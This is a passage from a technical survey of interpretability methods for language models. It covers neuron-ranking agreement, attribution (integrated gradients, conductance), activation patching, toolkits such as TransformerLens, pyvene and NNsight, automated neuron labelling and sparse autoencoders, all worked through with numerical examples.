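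That argument is reasonable, but the six methods are far from independent. Elastic net, Lasso and Ridge are the same classifier with different penalties, so when each is compared with the other five methods, two of those five are close variants of it. Probeless is also related to them, since a linear regression probe with a very strong L2 penalty would rank neurons in the same order. The classifiers here are logistic and their penalties moderate, so their rankings won't match Probeless exactly, but some of the agreement probably comes from the methods' shared mathematics rather than from the network.

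Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could form a "lobby" and distort the result. Their figures suggest that two redundant entries would be enough to move a method from last place to first. The Gaussian method comes last, with an average of 0.086 over five other methods, or 0.43 in total. Adding an exact copy of it to the panel would raise its average to (0.43 + 1)/6 = 0.24, because the copy agrees with it perfectly. If Probeless overlaps with the Gaussian method by about 0.09, its own average would fall to about 0.24 as well. With a second copy, the Gaussian method would lead by 0.35 to 0.22.

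Mean Select shows the same problem. Fan and colleagues present it as a case study in assessing a new method, and count its high scores (a NeuronVote of 0.40 to 0.48 in BERT) as a reason for confidence. But the numerator of its formula is the Probeless formula, and it agrees most with Probeless, which they acknowledge is unsurprising. Its overlap with elastic net and Lasso is better evidence, though both also agree closely with Probeless.

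The last layer is harder to interpret. The table shows NeuronVote for parts of speech in layers 6 and 12:

| Method | BERT 6 | BERT 12 | RoBERTa 6 | RoBERTa 12 | XLM-R 6 | XLM-R 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.497 |
| Elastic net | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.495 | 0.380 | 0.531 | 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.453 | 0.350 | 0.471 | 0.267 |
| Ridge | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.455 |

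The scores of elastic net and Lasso fall sharply in layer 12, and Ridge overtakes them in two of the three models. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R are highly correlated, which suits Ridge, and they take the stability of Probeless as further support for this explanation. Correlated neurons would also mean that a low score need not show that a method is wrong. If ten neurons carry the same signal, Probeless lists all ten and Ridge gives weight to all ten, so they agree. Lasso picks one or two of them and fills its list with other neurons. It is designed to do this, which makes it the better choice for a user who wants a short list without duplicates, despite its lower score. The same may be true of the Gaussian method, which adds a neuron only if it improves on those already chosen.

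Even independent methods can make the same mistake, because they all use the same labels and activations. Suppose a neuron responds to any word ending in -s, and the methods are looking for neurons that detect third-person singular verbs such as "drops". The dataset has 100 of these verbs and 100 other words, 15 of which also end in -s. If the neuron's activation is 1 on words ending in -s and 0 on the rest, its difference of means is 0.85, its IoU is 100/115 = 0.87, and a classifier using it alone labels 185 of the 200 words correctly. Nearly every method would rank it highly, and their agreement would seem to confirm that it is a verb neuron. If the 100 other words were all plural nouns ending in -s, the difference of means would be zero. Exposing this error requires better negative examples rather than more ranking methods.

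NeuroX offers another easy check that Fan and colleagues don't report using. Its extractor can load a model with random weights, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. If the ranking methods agree just as well on this untrained model, their agreement comes from the words and the methods, not from anything the model has learned.

Interventions would test the rankings more directly. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments on multilingual BERT, Probeless usually did best and the Gaussian method worst, which matches the order here. But their test was also biased towards Probeless, so neither result independently confirms the other.

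## Toolkits that attribute outputs and edit running models, 2019–2026

NeuroX mostly starts from a concept, whereas attribution and intervention toolkits start from something the model did, such as giving "are" a higher probability than "is". Attribution can score input words as well as neurons, and it takes little enough compute to cover every neuron in a model. An intervention can then check whether the high-scoring neurons affect the output.

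### From Captum to Interpreto

Facebook's Captum (2019) is a collection of attribution algorithms for any PyTorch model, including image classifiers. It can score internal layers and neurons as well as inputs. Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT, 2020) is a browser application in which users edit a sentence, compare two models' predictions and see which words influenced each prediction. Ecco, the library behind Alammar's part-of-speech experiment, displays attributions for each word a language model generates. Inseq (2023) specialises in generated text. It treats each new word as a separate prediction and scores both the source text and the words generated so far. Its developers used it to examine gender bias in translation, which Bau and colleagues had tried to correct by changing neurons.

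The newest of these libraries, *Interpreto*, appeared in December 2025 (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025). It has ten attribution methods for Hugging Face models. Four perturb the input and measure the effect on the output. The simplest of these, occlusion, removes one word at a time. The other six use gradients. In one demonstration, a BERT emotion classifier assigns "joy" to the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", and the library attributes this mainly to the word "thrilled". Most attributions take seconds, because they need only 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations.

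Interpreto also has a module for concepts. It collects activations from one layer, treats either single neurons or learned combinations of them as concepts, labels these concepts, and estimates how much each one matters for the output. It doesn't yet accept concepts the user has defined in advance, which NeuroX is designed to work with.

Poché and colleagues illustrate the difference between the modules with an invented scenario in which a user is debugging an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, but many predictions are wrong. The concept module's output then suggests that the model hardly separates "fear" from "sadness", and the user discovers that two data sources number the emotions differently. The scenario shows how sensible-looking highlights can come from a system that doesn't work.

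### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can be misleading where the output has levelled off. Suppose a review classifier adds up the positive evidence from two words and caps the total at 1:

*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

If "superb" contributes 1.5 and "nice" contributes 0.5, the total is 2 and the score is 1. A small change to either number leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though the score comes entirely from these two words.

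Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging gradients over a range of inputs. The user chooses a baseline *x*′, an input that is supposed to carry no information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input *x*, and the score of input *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)

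With a baseline of (0, 0), the total evidence at step α is 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 from then on, so its average is 0.5. "Superb" gets 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and "nice" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. The scores always add up to this difference if the integral is exact.

Programs approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, so this sum can be wrong. With five steps at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the third falls on the corner of the function, and the scores add up to 0.8 or 1.2 depending on which gradient the program uses there. Captum can report this discrepancy, and the user should increase the number of steps if it is large.

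Other methods give different scores for the same two words:

| Method | "superb" | "nice" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, and occlusion measures the effect of removing one word while keeping the other. The last row uses a baseline review that already scores 1, so there is no difference to explain. A reported attribution is therefore incomplete without its method and baseline.

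In a language model, each *x*ᵢ is one coordinate of a token's embedding, and a library usually sums the scores of all the coordinates to get one score per token. The baseline is often a vector of zeros or the embedding of a padding token, which fills up short texts. Neither is obviously neutral for the model.

### Scoring a neuron in the same way

A neuron's activation also changes as the input moves away from the baseline. Multiplying each small change by the output's gradient with respect to the neuron, and adding up the products, gives a score that its inventors call conductance. Captum includes it. For a neuron *u* with activation *n*ᵤ:

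Cond(*u*) = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*n*ᵤ) × (d*n*ᵤ/dα) dα

The capped classifier can be built from two units like those in an MLP block, which set negative values to zero:

*n*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *n*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), *F* = *n*₁ − *n*₂

From the baseline to the review, *n*₁ rises from 0 to 2 and *n*₂ from 0 to 1. Their conductances are 2 and −1, which again add up to 1. Ablation gives matching results in this case, since setting *n*₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting *n*₂ to zero raises it by 1. The two measures could differ if there were further nonlinear layers between the neurons and the output.

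A probe could rank both neurons near the top for the concept "positive sentiment", because both activations rise with positive words. The ranking would correctly show that *n*₂ carries information about sentiment, but a reader could easily take it to mean that *n*₂ makes the classifier more positive, when it lowers the score to enforce the cap. Conductance avoids this error, but it can't label the concept a neuron responds to. A conductance of −1 could equally come from a neuron that detects complaints.

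### Do the scores depend on what the model has learned?

One test of an attribution method is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones. The scores should change completely, since this erases what the model learned in training. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that several methods failed this test on image classifiers. Their explanations for networks with random weights resembled those for trained networks, both visually and in numerical comparisons.

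Sundararajan and Taly replied in the same year that, for integrated gradients, the similarity came from ignoring the signs of the scores and including pixels that scored zero only because they were identical to the baseline. With both corrected, the scores for the trained and the random network were uncorrelated.

A small invented example shows how large this effect can be. An image has eight pixels, and the last four are black, like the baseline:

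| Network | Scores for the eight pixels |
|---|---|
| Trained | 3, −3, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Random | 3, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The absolute values of all eight scores have a correlation of 0.67. With the signs restored and the black pixels left out, it falls to 0.10. The reply therefore seems right about integrated gradients. However, many displays colour words or pixels by the size of the score alone, which hardly distinguishes a trained network from a random one.

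Passing the test shows only that a method depends on the weights, and such a method can still describe the computation badly. Interpreto therefore includes two measures of faithfulness. Deletion removes words from the most to the least important and records how fast the output falls, and insertion adds them back in the same order. In the review example, deleting "superb" first takes the score from 1 to 0.5 to 0, while deleting "nice" first leaves it at 1 for a step, so deletion favours the order given by integrated gradients. It also favours occlusion by design, since both remove words. The neuron rankings had a similar problem when researchers tested each one with the probe that had produced it.

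### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input, whereas ablation replaces it with zero or an average. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines activation patching as running the model on a clean prompt while overwriting one component's output with its value from a run on a counterfactual prompt.

In this example, the clean prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the counterfactual is "The key to the cabinet". GPT-2 splits each into five tokens, so their positions match. The steps below use invented numbers.

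1. Run the clean prompt and record the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The difference is 3.0.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt, save its activations, and record the same difference. It is −2.0.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the model reaches the chosen layer, overwrite the vector at one position with the saved vector from the same place.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new difference.

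To compare patches, divide the change by the whole gap between the two prompts:

effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − counterfactual)

| Layer output replaced | New difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, at "keys" | −1.5 | 0.90 |
| Layer 3, at "cabinet" | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Layer 10, at "keys" | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Layer 10, at "cabinet" | −1.8 | 0.96 |

With these results, the information that decides between "are" and "is" would be at the noun in layer 3 and at the last token in layer 10. An attention block between those layers must have moved it.

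Some patches are guaranteed to have a large effect. Replacing a layer's output at all five positions always gives an effect of 1, because everything after that layer is then computed from the counterfactual's values. Replacing the embedding of "keys" with that of "key" also gives 1, because it swaps the word. The informative patches are the small ones, such as a single position in the middle of the model or a few neurons.

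Patching every layer output of a 12-layer model at five positions takes only 60 runs. Patching its MLP neurons one at a time is as slow as ablating them one at a time, but gradients offer a shortcut:

estimated change = (counterfactual activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation

Two runs and one gradient computation give this estimate for every neuron at once. The estimate fails where the output has levelled off, as in the review example. If the output is min(1, *n*) and *n* falls from 2 to 0, the true change is −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero and so is the estimate. The average gradient between 2 and 0 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in *n*, −2, gives the correct −1. This is integrated gradients again, with the counterfactual activation as the baseline.

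The three main intervention toolkits all support patching and differ mainly in how they connect to the model. All three work on models that are already trained. *Comgra* (Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a library for networks still in training. It records activations and gradients so that a developer can later compare an ablated run with a normal one without repeating either.

### TransformerLens: one set of names for every model

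Until 2026, TransformerLens contained its own implementation of the transformer. The developers had to map each new architecture into this implementation to support it and give its parts the library's common names. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this was "a beautiful design in theory" but that support for new models kept falling behind, and that every difference from the Hugging Face version was a possible source of bugs.

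Some of the differences were deliberate. By default, TransformerLens rearranged a model's weights when loading it, which made contributions easier to trace and left the output the same apart from rounding. For example, the normalisation step before each block rescales the vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. TransformerLens folded these factors into the next weights. Suppose the rescaled vector is (1, 2), the factors are (2, 0.5) and the next weights are (3, 4). The original model computes 3 × (2 × 1) + 4 × (0.5 × 2) = 10. After folding, the weights are (6, 2) and the result is 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10. But the value that a user reads after the normalisation step has changed from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so the second coordinate is now larger than the first.

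A second change, centring, matters more for neuron rankings. In models whose normalisation subtracts the average of the vector anyway, TransformerLens removed that average in advance from everything the blocks write to the residual stream. For two tokens and a layer three neurons wide:

| Token | Original layer output | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 3) | (2, −2, 0) |
| B | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |

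The second neuron has the same activation on both tokens in the original model, but after centring its activations differ by 2. A ranking by difference of means would give this neuron a score of zero in the original model and might place it near the top in the centred one, although the two versions produce identical text. MLP activations don't have this problem, because neither change affects a unit's value after the nonlinearity.

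Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, drops the reimplementation. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks to it through a separate adapter for each architecture. According to Larson, support grew from roughly two dozen model families at the release of version 2.0 to 48 architectures, covering 9,000 models. A test suite compares each adapter's output with that of the original model.

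The new loader applies folding and centring only if the user asks for them. This is better for anyone who combines tools. NeuroX also reads the unmodified Hugging Face model, so a ranking from NeuroX now refers to the same values in both tools. When an old project is updated, however, a probe trained on version 2 activations will run on version 3 activations without an error and give wrong results. The TransformerLens migration guide recommends `enable_compatibility_mode` to restore the old processing.

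The hooks also have new names. For example, the hook for the input to the first block was called `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still work throughout version 3, but Larson lists them among the candidates for removal in version 4.

Reimplementation also introduced small numerical differences from the original model, which can grow in mixture-of-experts models. These models have several MLP blocks, called experts, in each layer and send each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.5000, a rounding error of 0.0002 can send the token to the second expert instead of the first, which changes all later activations. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the output scores has a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. That is harmless next to the gap of 5 in the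 patching example, but it could matter in a search for single neurons with tiny effects.

### pyvene: interventions as data

Stanford NLP's *pyvene* separates the description of an intervention from the code that carries it out. The user writes a configuration as a Python dictionary, specifying the layer, the component and the kind of change, and the library attaches the necessary hooks. Because the description is data, researchers can save it, publish it on Hugging Face and reuse it. They can also combine several interventions, in parallel or in sequence, or restrict one to certain neurons or steps of text generation.

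The library works with any PyTorch model, including older recurrent networks such as the LSTMs in the first NeuroX papers. A new architecture doesn't have to be reimplemented, but someone still has to identify which part of it is "the MLP activation of layer 5". If a later version of the model's code renames a part or returns its output in a different form, a saved configuration dictionary will no longer mean the same thing.

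Interventions in pyvene can also contain trainable parameters (*pyvene*, 2024). An optimiser then searches for the part of a representation whose replacement has the desired effect, so the user doesn't have to choose neurons in advance. This search can find information spread over many neurons, but it can also exploit accidental patterns in the training prompts. The result, like a probe, therefore needs testing on other prompts. The latest release of the library is 0.1.8.

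### NNsight: ordinary code inside a running model

NNsight lets the user write normal PyTorch instructions inside a marked block of code, and runs them at the right moments as the model runs. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three MLP activations in one layer to 10 makes the model complete the sentence with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes six lines with PyTorch's own hooks and three with NNsight. The example is meant to compare the code, and it doesn't show how special those three neurons are because it doesn't try three others.

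In its original design, NNsight turns these instructions into an intervention graph before running them. The graph records which values to read from the model, what to compute from them, and where to put the results. It can't contain cycles. For example, a user can't copy layer 8's output into layer 3 of the same run, because layer 8 depends on layer 3. NNsight can save the graph as a file and send it to another computer, so users can run experiments remotely.

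By version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight* had switched to running the user's code in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value and continues once the model has produced it. The user therefore has to request layers in the order the model runs them. The current version, 0.8.4, is from 23 November 2026.

NNsight supports new Hugging Face architectures without extra work, but it inherits their inconsistent names. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. Hugging Face also sometimes changes what a layer returns. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that since version 4.54 of the transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers have returned a plain array of activations instead of a tuple (a list whose first item is that array), which caused silent bugs in many experiments.

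The documentation for GPT-2 shows how such a bug can arise. In NNsight 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returned a tuple, and users wrote `output[0]` to get the activations. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4, the layer now returns the array itself. The same expression therefore selects the first prompt in the batch:

| Code | With a tuple | With a plain array |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | zeroes the layer for all prompts | zeroes the layer for the first prompt only |
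| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | zeroes the last token of every prompt | zeroes the last neuron at every token of the first prompt |

Neither line raises an error. With the second, a researcher may conclude that removing the last token's whole vector has little effect, when the code removed only one neuron out of 768. The indexing alone can therefore produce a null result. Printing the activations before and after the change is a quick way to check.

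Dumas's nnterp, a small library on top of NNsight, automates such checks. It gives corresponding parts of over 50 model variants the same names while keeping the original Hugging Face code. When it loads a model, it tests whether outputs have the expected shape and whether interventions change the result. These tests caught the transformers 4.54 problem on the first day. At the time of the 2025 paper, nnterp's common names covered an MLP block's output but not the activations inside it, so users who wanted to analyse MLP neurons still had to find them in each architecture.

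### Speed, and the trouble with large models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries, in seconds, on the same computer with one batch of 32 prompts. Baukit is an older set of tools for hooks.

| Library | Loading GPT2-XL | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
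| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

They conclude that speed is no reason to prefer one library to another, except that TransformerLens loads slowly, which they attribute to its conversion of the weights. In their figures, TransformerLens also took almost three times as long to patch GPT2-XL, but their conclusion holds for most purposes. The TransformerLens figures are for the old reimplementation, so they are weak evidence about version 3.

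All of these models fit on one GPU, and so did most of the models that researchers were studying. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 interpretability papers from a survey by Ferrando and colleagues and compared the largest open model in each by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models existed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to store them at two bytes each, and recording activations takes more. But small models are also easier to understand and take less computation to test thoroughly, so some researchers probably chose them on purpose.

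The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service run from Northeastern University, is meant to remove the engineering obstacle. It keeps large open models loaded on its own computers and runs experiments that users send from NNsight by adding `remote=True` to their code. Several users can share one copy of a model without their interventions affecting each other. In tests with the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, larger models took longer to load on one's own hardware, whereas NDIF already had them loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay to each patch, but using NDIF still saved time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

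The service also computes results on the servers that host the model. Petals, an older system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's computer, which changes them and sends them back. In a model whose layer outputs are 8,192 numbers wide, the output of one layer for 1,500 tokens is about 25 megabytes. Sending it takes 0.4 seconds in each direction on the 60-megabyte-per-second connection that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used. NDIF can instead return only the final result, such as the difference between two output scores, which is a few bytes. NDIF was much faster than Petals at patching and about as fast at ordinary text processing. It offers only models that it hosts and whose providers have given the user access, and closed models such as Claude are not available.

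### Models split across several GPUs

Researchers who run a very large model on their own cluster have to split it over several GPUs. One common method, tensor parallelism, divides each layer among the GPUs. If four GPUs share an MLP block with 28,000 units, each computes 7,000. Counting from zero, unit 10,000 of the block is unit 3,000 on the second GPU. A hook attached to one GPU therefore returns only a quarter of the MLP neurons, numbered by their position on that GPU rather than in the full block. Layer outputs are easier to handle because the GPUs add up their partial results after each block and all end up with the same vector.

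TransformerLens version 2 could spread a model over several devices. TransformerBridge, the newest loader, was released without this option, and the migration guide describes the right approach as still being worked out.

*vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 plugin whose code the UK government publishes, adds hooks to vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. vLLM processes text from many requests at once, so the plugin tracks which tokens belong to each request and applies that request's changes only to them. Its developers wanted to study very large models because some behaviour may not occur in small ones. They cite Read and others, who found awareness of being tested in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, but not in smaller models. Using 16 H100 GPUs, *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5 over 371 examples in under four and a half minutes.

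The plugin's developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B on a single GPU while recording one layer's output. The plugin was 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, 11 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3, and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers note that they had tuned it on the cluster where they ran the comparison. They also tested an unreleased version of NNsight, which matched the plugin's speed on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so the eleven-fold advantage is out of date.

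The plugin gives access only to layer outputs. That suits probes and steering, but someone who wants to patch MLP neurons in a trillion-parameter model would have to extend it. The developers say coding agents can add hooks fairly easily.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, split models of up to 70 billion parameters across four GPUs. They record activations during normal text generation and afterwards decode them into the words they would predict, a technique called the logit lens. For 1,500 tokens and 80 layers, with 8,192 numbers per vector, the activations contain about 983 million numbers, which take just under 2 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each.

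Their approach is sound, but their speed figures are harder to trust, and the numbers need to be measured again. They report a speedup of up to 41 times on Llama-3.1-8B, but the baseline is their own version of an older tool that reruns the model for each layer. The model has 32 layers, so most of the gain comes from avoiding that repetition. One table caption still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results", and another table lists steering results for layers 35 and 62 of the same 32-layer model.

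### What follows from a successful patch

If the patch at "keys" in layer 3 really has an effect of 0.90, then the vector at that position contains most of the information that distinguishes the two prompts for this choice, and later layers use that information. A probe couldn't have shown that later layers use it. Patching also disturbs the model less than ablation does, because the replacement is a value that the model produces for a real sentence. This avoids the problem that Yavuz found with zeroing.

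This doesn't show that the vector represents grammatical number, because the prompts also differ in spelling, with only one noun ending in -s. A pair such as "The geese near the cabinet" and "The goose near the cabinet" would separate the two explanations, as would a control with two plural nouns. In that control, replacing the vector for "keys" with the one for "locks" should leave the preference for "are" almost unchanged.

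The direction of the patch matters too. Imagine two neurons, *a* and *b*, that are both 1 for the clean prompt and both 0 for the counterfactual:

| Output computed as | Put counterfactual *a* into the clean run | Put clean *a* into the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| larger of *a* and *b* | stays 1: no effect | rises from 0 to 1: full effect |
| smaller of *a* and *b* | falls from 1 to 0: full effect | stays 0: no effect |

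In the first row, either neuron is enough to produce the output, so replacing one in the clean run changes nothing. In the second row, the output needs both neurons. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss neuron *a* in one of these cases, so it is worth patching in both directions.

Patching a whole layer's output also can't confirm a neuron ranking, because it changes every neuron in the layer at once. A better test would patch only the top 50 neurons and compare the effect with that of patching 50 random neurons from the same layer, using many sentence pairs that were not used to make the ranking. If the top 50 had an effect of 0.6 and the random ones 0.05, the top 50 would include neurons that the model uses for this choice. However, another set of 50 might have an equally large effect, and the experiment would not show what each neuron responds to on its own.

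## Automatic labels for neurons and sparse features, 2023–2026

A language model has too many neurons for people to read the texts that most strongly activate each one, so since 2023 researchers have mostly used other language models to do this. Many have also switched from labelling neurons to labelling the features of sparse autoencoders, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

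### Neurons that respond to several things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits a polysemantic neuron like this one.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. (Cammarata challenged this hypothesis in 2026.) In this invented example, two layer-output neurons store three concepts:

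| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| City | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron has a clear meaning on its own, but the two values together identify the concept. This only works if the concepts rarely occur together. When all three are present, their values add up to (0, 0), the same as when none are.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that some neurons in seven Pythia models respond to several unrelated properties of text, while others appear to respond to only one. The study trained probes to detect over 100 properties and limited each probe to a few MLP neurons, sometimes just one, which left it little room to memorise words.

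In the early layers, some single neurons distinguished "social security" almost perfectly from phrases with only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, these neurons were also active on many unrelated phrases. The sum of three of these neurons' activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else. For example, if each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security" and on its own set of other phrases, and no phrase is in two sets, the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase.

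Neurons in the middle layers responded more clearly to single features. One was active on the keyword "return" only in code written in Go, although many programming languages use that word. Another responded to French. In the smallest model, zeroing one French neuron raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, zeroing one neuron raised that loss by only 0.2%.

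Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because a sample of text can easily miss a rare second trigger. In one neuron, less than half of the activations were on the titles of scientific papers, and the rest were on section titles. The neuron still had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, because section titles were so rare among the other test examples that they hardly affected the score.

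Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks whose neurons would each have one meaning, and they explain their failure with a thought experiment. A neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model can predict the token with certainty there, but must split its probability evenly between three tokens in the other contexts. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues decided to decompose trained networks instead.

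### Labelling neurons with GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 labelling method has four steps. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each.

1. Run the model on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens and record every MLP activation.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, with a number next to each token, and ask for a short description.
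3. Give GPT-4 this description and new excerpts without the numbers, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The correlation is the label's score. It covers all tokens of ten excerpts, five with high activations and five random ones. Here is a miniature version with two excerpts of four tokens, for an imaginary neuron that responds only to "2000":

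| | in | the | year | 2000 | they | bought | the | house | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "the years 2000 and 2001" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Predicted from "words about dates" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

The first label gets a perfect score even though it is half wrong, because "2001" doesn't occur in either excerpt.

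*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average score of only 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported over 1,000 labels that scored at least 0.8, but described most of the corresponding neurons as not very interesting. Human labels also scored low, though higher than GPT-4's, so the neurons are probably part of the problem. The prompt mattered for weaker models. Lee and colleagues raised the average score of GPT-3.5's labels from 0.17 to 0.21 by showing the model plain text and a list of the most activating tokens, but the same change made no difference to GPT-4.

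Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores fell in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI also searched for combinations of neurons that would be easy to describe. In layer 10, these scored 0.72 on average, against 0.15 for single neurons. A large gap was to be expected because the search adjusted each combination to raise its score, but the result does show that describable combinations exist where describable neurons are scarce.

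In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model for a capital letter or count sentences, and correlation doesn't distinguish the two. OpenAI's second score addresses this by replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs. The score is 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as it would with the neuron fixed at its average. Because this takes much more computation, the paper mostly uses correlation.

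### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for the combinations of neurons automatically. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on the recorded activations of a finished model. For an activation vector *x*, the first half (the encoder) calculates the activation of each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

The second half (the decoder) rebuilds the vector from the features:

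*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each feature has a vector *w*ᵢ that detects it and a direction *d*ᵢ that it adds to the result, much like the units of an MLP block. The constants *b* and *c*ᵢ are also learned. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises having many active features. There are usually several times as many features as neurons.

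In the example with numbers, colours and cities, a good autoencoder would have three features whose vectors *w* and *d* are the rows of the table. For a colour, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). The number feature gets −0.5 and the city feature gets 0.25 − 0.76 = −0.5, and both become 0. The colour feature gets 0.25 + 0.76 = 1 (rounded), so it is the only active feature, as it should be. If a number and a colour occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Both features are then active at 0.5 instead of 1, and the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be.

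Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and studied one of these autoencoders, which had 4,096 features, in detail. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is highly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic text. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, has a feature whose activations correlate with those of the Arabic feature at 0.91.

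They chose this feature because Arabic script is easy to define, so it doesn't show how good a typical feature is. It does answer the objection that features might describe only the text and not the model. The autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output, so its training doesn't force a feature to have a sensible effect on that output.

An autoencoder also leaves out part of the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Even perfect labels for all those features would not describe what was lost. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful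 requests, while those trained on chats had one.

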